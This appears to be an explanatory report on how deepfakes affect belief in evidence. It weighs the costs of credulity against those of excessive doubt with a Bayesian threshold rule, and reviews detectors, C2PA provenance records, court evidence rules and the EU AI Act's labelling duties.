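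A trusted outlet can also lose its advantage by using AI carelessly. In another experiment, AI images raised demand for a newsletter by about 10 percentage points among people who didn't recognise them as AI, and lowered it by about as much among people who did. These two groups may differ in other ways, so recognition may not be the whole cause. But the finding suggests that a newspaper could lose readers who came to it to avoid AI images if they notice it using them.

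A second, larger SZ experiment tested a more helpful approach. The registered design, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), split about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups. One group received an article with a quiz on AI-generated videos and advice on spotting them, another received a link to a different SZ story, and the third received no email. The second and third groups let the researchers separate the effect of the deepfake lesson from that of any email that sends people to the newspaper. The registry lists the experiment as completed in October 2025, but the researchers' slides from July 2026 do not include its results.

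## What each error costs and what would reduce it

### If people believe too much

When people believe too much, anyone willing to fabricate evidence can influence what others think. Making and posting a fake video takes minutes, while checking it may mean finding the original footage or someone who was there. X's users typically wait hours for a Community Note, and a fake confession still influences people who have read a warning. Even a correction that everyone accepts may come after people have voted or transferred money.

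The harm a fake does depends partly on what else people know. People can weigh a forged speech by a well-known politician against years of other information, which may be one reason deepfakes have persuaded people no more than the same words in writing. A fake can do more harm when it is almost the only evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and prosecutors obtained an indictment for something that had never happened. The government later had the case dismissed, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed it.

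Smaller frauds can add up too. *Can You Trust What You See?* mentions shoppers who allegedly sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The shopping platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures.

### If people believe too little

When people believe too little, genuine evidence persuades fewer of them. A bystander's video of a crime can help expose it only if strangers accept the video as real. If they don't, the person shown committing the crime can deny it at little risk. Fabricators lose influence too, but some of them only want to confuse people, and widespread doubt helps them do that.

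*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) raises the further concern that spectacular AI images of wars and disasters may change people's idea of what destruction looks like, making real footage seem too ordinary to be convincing. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

People who can't tell whether a video is real may decide whether to believe it based on who sent it. That favours established newspapers, but also any government or podcaster whose audience already trusts them. It most disadvantages unknown witnesses, whose footage is less likely to be believed. If a trusted source is wrong, its followers can dismiss footage that would have shown them the mistake.

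Doubt about one video also matters more when there is little else to compare it with. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, reports that journalists have far less public footage from Iran and Gaza than they had from Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

### A rule for choosing between the errors

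A simple rule combines the costs of the two errors with the base rate q.

If a certain glitch appears in 20% of fakes and 1% of real items, seeing it favours "fake" over "real" by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by q/(1−q), the odds of a fake before anyone looks, to give the odds after seeing the glitch.

Then compare the two possible mistakes. Calling an item fake does harm only if it is real, and accepting it does harm only if it is fake. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a person should call the item fake when the evidence favours "fake" by more than

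[(1−q)/q] × [cost of rejecting a real item ÷ cost of accepting a fake]

If accepting a fake and rejecting a real item are equally bad, the threshold is 19 when 5% of items are fake and 1 when half are. If accepting a fake is ten times as bad, the threshold at 5% drops to 1.9. The table adds some invented but realistic cases.

| | Share of fakes | Worse mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in a feed with few fakes | 5% | Equally bad | 19 |
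| Post in a feed with many fakes | 50% | Equally bad | 1 |
| Phone call to a bank | 0.1% | Accepting a fake, 1,000 times worse | 1 |
| Prosecution's video in a criminal trial | 5% | Accepting a fake, 10 times worse | 1.9 |
| Defendant's alibi video | 5% | Rejecting a real item, 10 times worse | 190 |

Suppose a caller asks a bank to transfer £5,000. If the voice is cloned and the bank believes it, the customer loses the money. If the bank wrongly suspects a real customer, it can quickly correct the mistake by calling the number in its records, which costs perhaps £5 in staff time and annoyance. If one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, the average loss from trusting a call is also £5, so the bank should call back at the slightest sign of a fake. For a £10,000 transfer, the average loss is £10, so it should call back even without such a sign.

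A court cannot easily undo its mistakes. Rejecting a defendant's genuine alibi video could send an innocent person to prison, so the court should need very strong evidence before calling it fake. Accepting a fake video from the prosecution could have the same result, so the court should reject a prosecution video on much weaker evidence of fakery. A court also has time to obtain the original file and question the person who filmed it, which will often be better than deciding immediately whether the video is real.

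Ordinary judgement rarely provides strong enough evidence to meet these thresholds. The 136 people in *Can You Trust What You See?* called 65.4% of the synthetic pictures synthetic, but also 35.8% of the real ones. One person's verdict of "synthetic" was therefore only 1.8 times as likely for a synthetic picture as for a real one, which is just short of even the 1.9 threshold.

### Finding fakes

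Software can provide stronger evidence. LeeYouk tested an AI-image detector that flagged 73% of fully AI-generated pictures and 3% of real ones, a ratio of about 24 to 1, which is just above the threshold of 19. At a base rate of 5%, a flagged picture would have a 56% chance of being fake. The ratio is uncertain because it depends on only three false alarms among 100 real pictures.

The detector did much worse on real photographs partly altered with AI. It flagged 35% of them and 6% of the originals. Such edits can matter a great deal. Abu-Fadel cites the verification expert Henk van Ess, who describes pictures that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform.

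Detecting fakes makes people less likely to believe them, but every false alarm discredits something genuine with the authority of a technical test, as happened with Netanyahu's café video. Detection will probably get harder as generators improve. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's Shira Anderson told a meeting of federal rule-makers in October 2026 that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist. Anderson works on provenance, so she knows the subject well but also represents the main alternative to detection.

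Suspecting a fake is also easier than proving one. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, September 2026) linked a jury's acquittal of an influencer in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution to the difficulty of proving that AI made something. A criminal jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so the acquittal does not mean that the jurors thought the content was real.

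### Proving what is real with C2PA

The other approach is to give genuine material a provenance record, which lets people verify where it came from and how it has changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records go by the name Content Credentials. They work in five steps:

1. A camera, phone or program that supports the standard creates a record when it saves a file. The record may give the device, the time and any use of AI.
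2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the record. Changing the picture changes the hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate links that key to a particular company or person.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record that refers back to the earlier one.
5. A viewer's software checks the signature and the certificate, then recalculates the hash. If the hashes differ, something has changed the file since the last signature.

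A valid C2PA record identifies who signed a file and shows that the file has not changed since, but it doesn't show that the scene was what it seemed to be. Someone could stage an event, or use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a very good screen. AI companies can also use C2PA to mark their own output, so a picture with a valid record may be AI-generated.

The record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and editing programs that don't support the standard may drop or invalidate it. Social media platforms often remove it too. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found that the platforms commonly stripped standard signs of AI origin from files and labeled only 61% of the test uploads that carried them. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in high-risk subjects carried a platform's label. A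 watermark hidden in the picture can survive a screenshot, but people can tamper with it.

Support for C2PA was patchy in 2026. Some cameras and phones could sign pictures, LinkedIn displayed Content Credentials when a file still had them, and Meta used technical signals in deciding which posts to label. We can't tell from this what share of the genuine pictures in people's feeds still had a record. The higher that share, the more strongly a missing record suggests that a picture isn't genuine.

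Suppose that 5% of pictures are fake and that no fake carries a record listing a camera as its source. The table shows how suspicious someone should be of a picture with no such record.

| Real pictures with an intact record | How far a missing record favours "fake" | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 6% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 51% |

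While few real pictures have records, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Once 95% of real pictures have records, the ratio passes the threshold of 19, so someone who considers both mistakes equally bad should reject every picture without one. Out of 1,000 pictures, that would remove all 50 fakes and about 48 real ones. Wider adoption therefore makes it harder for people without records to be believed. Many of the 48 real pictures might come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who removed the record to protect themselves.

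### Verifying footage before anyone disputes it

Human rights groups have particular reason to worry about this because their witnesses often need to stay anonymous. Some groups therefore document where footage came from before anyone challenges it. The International Bar Association launched an app for this, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. The app records the time and place with each picture, calculates a hash and sends a copy to a secure server. The group that runs the app can later show that the copy has not changed, without publishing the witness's name.

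Investigators can also check footage that reached them without such a record by comparing the buildings in it with satellite images, looking for other videos of the same event and trying to contact whoever filmed it. This is easier in the first days after the event, when the original file is probably still on someone's phone and other posts are still online.

But early verification needs staff and money before anyone knows which footage will matter. Abu-Fadel reports that Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that investigations once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now require costly software. The public also has to trust the group that did the checking.

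Authentic footage does not always settle what happened either. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, news organisations studied the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Showing viewers how a picture was made

A provenance record helps viewers only if they can understand it. LeeYouk and Karrie Karahalios of the MIT Media Lab built a prototype social media feed that shows more than an AI label. People who post a picture can say how and why they used AI, attach the original image and their prompts, and mark the parts that AI changed. Viewers can read these details, see a detector's result and blur the marked parts. Each profile shows how often its owner has disclosed using AI.

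In a study published in November 2026, 15 creators each posted three AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers judged nine posts. Viewers could approve of a disclosure without believing the picture. For an openly AI-generated picture of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.5 out of 5 on average, but their trust in the picture's authenticity at 1.7. They rated their trust in a photograph of graves with a declared AI enhancement at 3.5.

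These are encouraging but weak signs that details can help people respond in proportion to what AI did. The study had no comparison group with ordinary labels, and the pictures differed in subject as well as in how they were made. One viewer had less trust in the post with the graves because the editing seemed unnecessary, so honest disclosure can still reduce belief in a mostly genuine picture.

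The creators' disclosures were also unreliable. When they posted a fully generated picture of an airstrike, only six of the 15 marked nearly the whole image as AI-made, and another six marked nothing. One creator chose "audio cleanup" as the technique for three still pictures. These creators had no reason to deceive anyone, whereas a propagandist could lie convincingly on the same form.

The detector is supposed to catch undisclosed AI, but the study used only AI pictures that the detector had flagged correctly. In the separate test, the detector missed 65% of the partly edited pictures. If creators didn't declare such edits, the feed would label the pictures "No AI involvement detected", which could make viewers trust them more than if they had no label.

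### How well people judge legal evidence

Courts and people who settle small disputes already have to judge whether evidence is real. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, the mistakes depended on what a picture showed. Participants called 51% of real receipts synthetic and mistook 29% of fake ones for real. For pictures of damaged electronics, the figures were 31% and 43%. A customer with a genuine receipt could therefore lose a fair claim, and someone could win a false claim with a fake picture of a broken phone.

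Taking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longer on difficult pictures. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

A larger study found confidence much less useful as a guide to accuracy. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes how 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. They did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training made no difference. They were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately. Confidence may be a fair guide among similar photographs but a poor one across different media.

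Participants also accepted synthetic images and audio too readily and dismissed genuine video and text too readily. Telling jurors to be more suspicious of everything might therefore help with images but make them reject even more real video. There were only 28 items, however, so a few misleading ones could have strongly affected the results.

### Court rules on alleged deepfakes

US federal courts set a low bar for showing that evidence is authentic. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the scene is usually enough.

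The committee that proposes changes to these rules has drafted a stricter test for alleged AI fakes, Rule 901(c), described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it, at least in part. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough to do this, because a good fake can fool a witness too.

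Requiring initial evidence that a recording is fake protects genuine recordings from unsupported denials, and the higher standard that follows guards against convincing fakes. But that standard, "more likely than not", treats admitting a fake and excluding a genuine recording as equally serious mistakes, whoever offers the recording. Other rules partly make up for this in criminal trials, where the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

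The draft would not directly stop a lawyer from suggesting that nobody can believe any video these days. Furman's committee expects existing rules to handle that. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment in favour of a defendant whose lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured". But judges do not always intervene. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a trial in which the court let the defence question an agent about possible AI manipulation, although the defence could offer no support for the theory.

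Much depends on what counts as enough evidence to start an inquiry. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of eight relevant facts. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. Most of the rest concern the file's history, such as whether its metadata (background information stored with the file) is missing. That makes sense because people are bad at judging by eye. But screenshots and uploads often remove metadata from genuine files, so its absence should count for little on its own. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would require the challenger to give a specific reason for suspecting AI. Courts would then consider provenance, technical tests and expert advice together, without treating any one tool as decisive.

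Furman's committee concluded in May 2026 that a deepfake rule was not warranted for now, because few courts had faced the problem. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge to a photograph, video or recording. The survey covered only federal courts and could not count fakes that nobody noticed. The committee discussed the matter with AI experts in October. *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia, lists two evidence rules, 104 and 902, as open for comment until February 2027. Neither is the deepfake proposal. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

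Canada has taken a less formal route. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published updated guidelines to help federal judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

### The European Union's transparency duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, makes disclosure a legal duty. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, explains that companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it, and that people and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026) reports that AI systems already in use had until 2 December 2026 to adapt, and mentions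 exemptions for artistic, satirical and fictional works.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For text meant to inform the public, it focuses on material that has had no meaningful human review or editorial oversight, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. This limit is sensible because an editor who has checked an article can take responsibility for it, even if AI wrote the first draft.

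The law mainly addresses credulity. Deceivers can avoid it, as they can voluntary labels, by using software that adds no mark or by removing the mark afterwards. If platforms keep stripping marks from uploads, even honest disclosures won't reach viewers. Marking AI output also doesn't help a witness whose genuine video has no record.

Mike Masnick, in an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, argues that the burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. His example is Anthropic's watermark for text from its chatbot Claude. Such a watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, which leaves a pattern that software can detect. Masnick thinks Anthropic applied it more broadly than the law requires. The watermark can show that Claude probably produced a passage, but not whether it is accurate.
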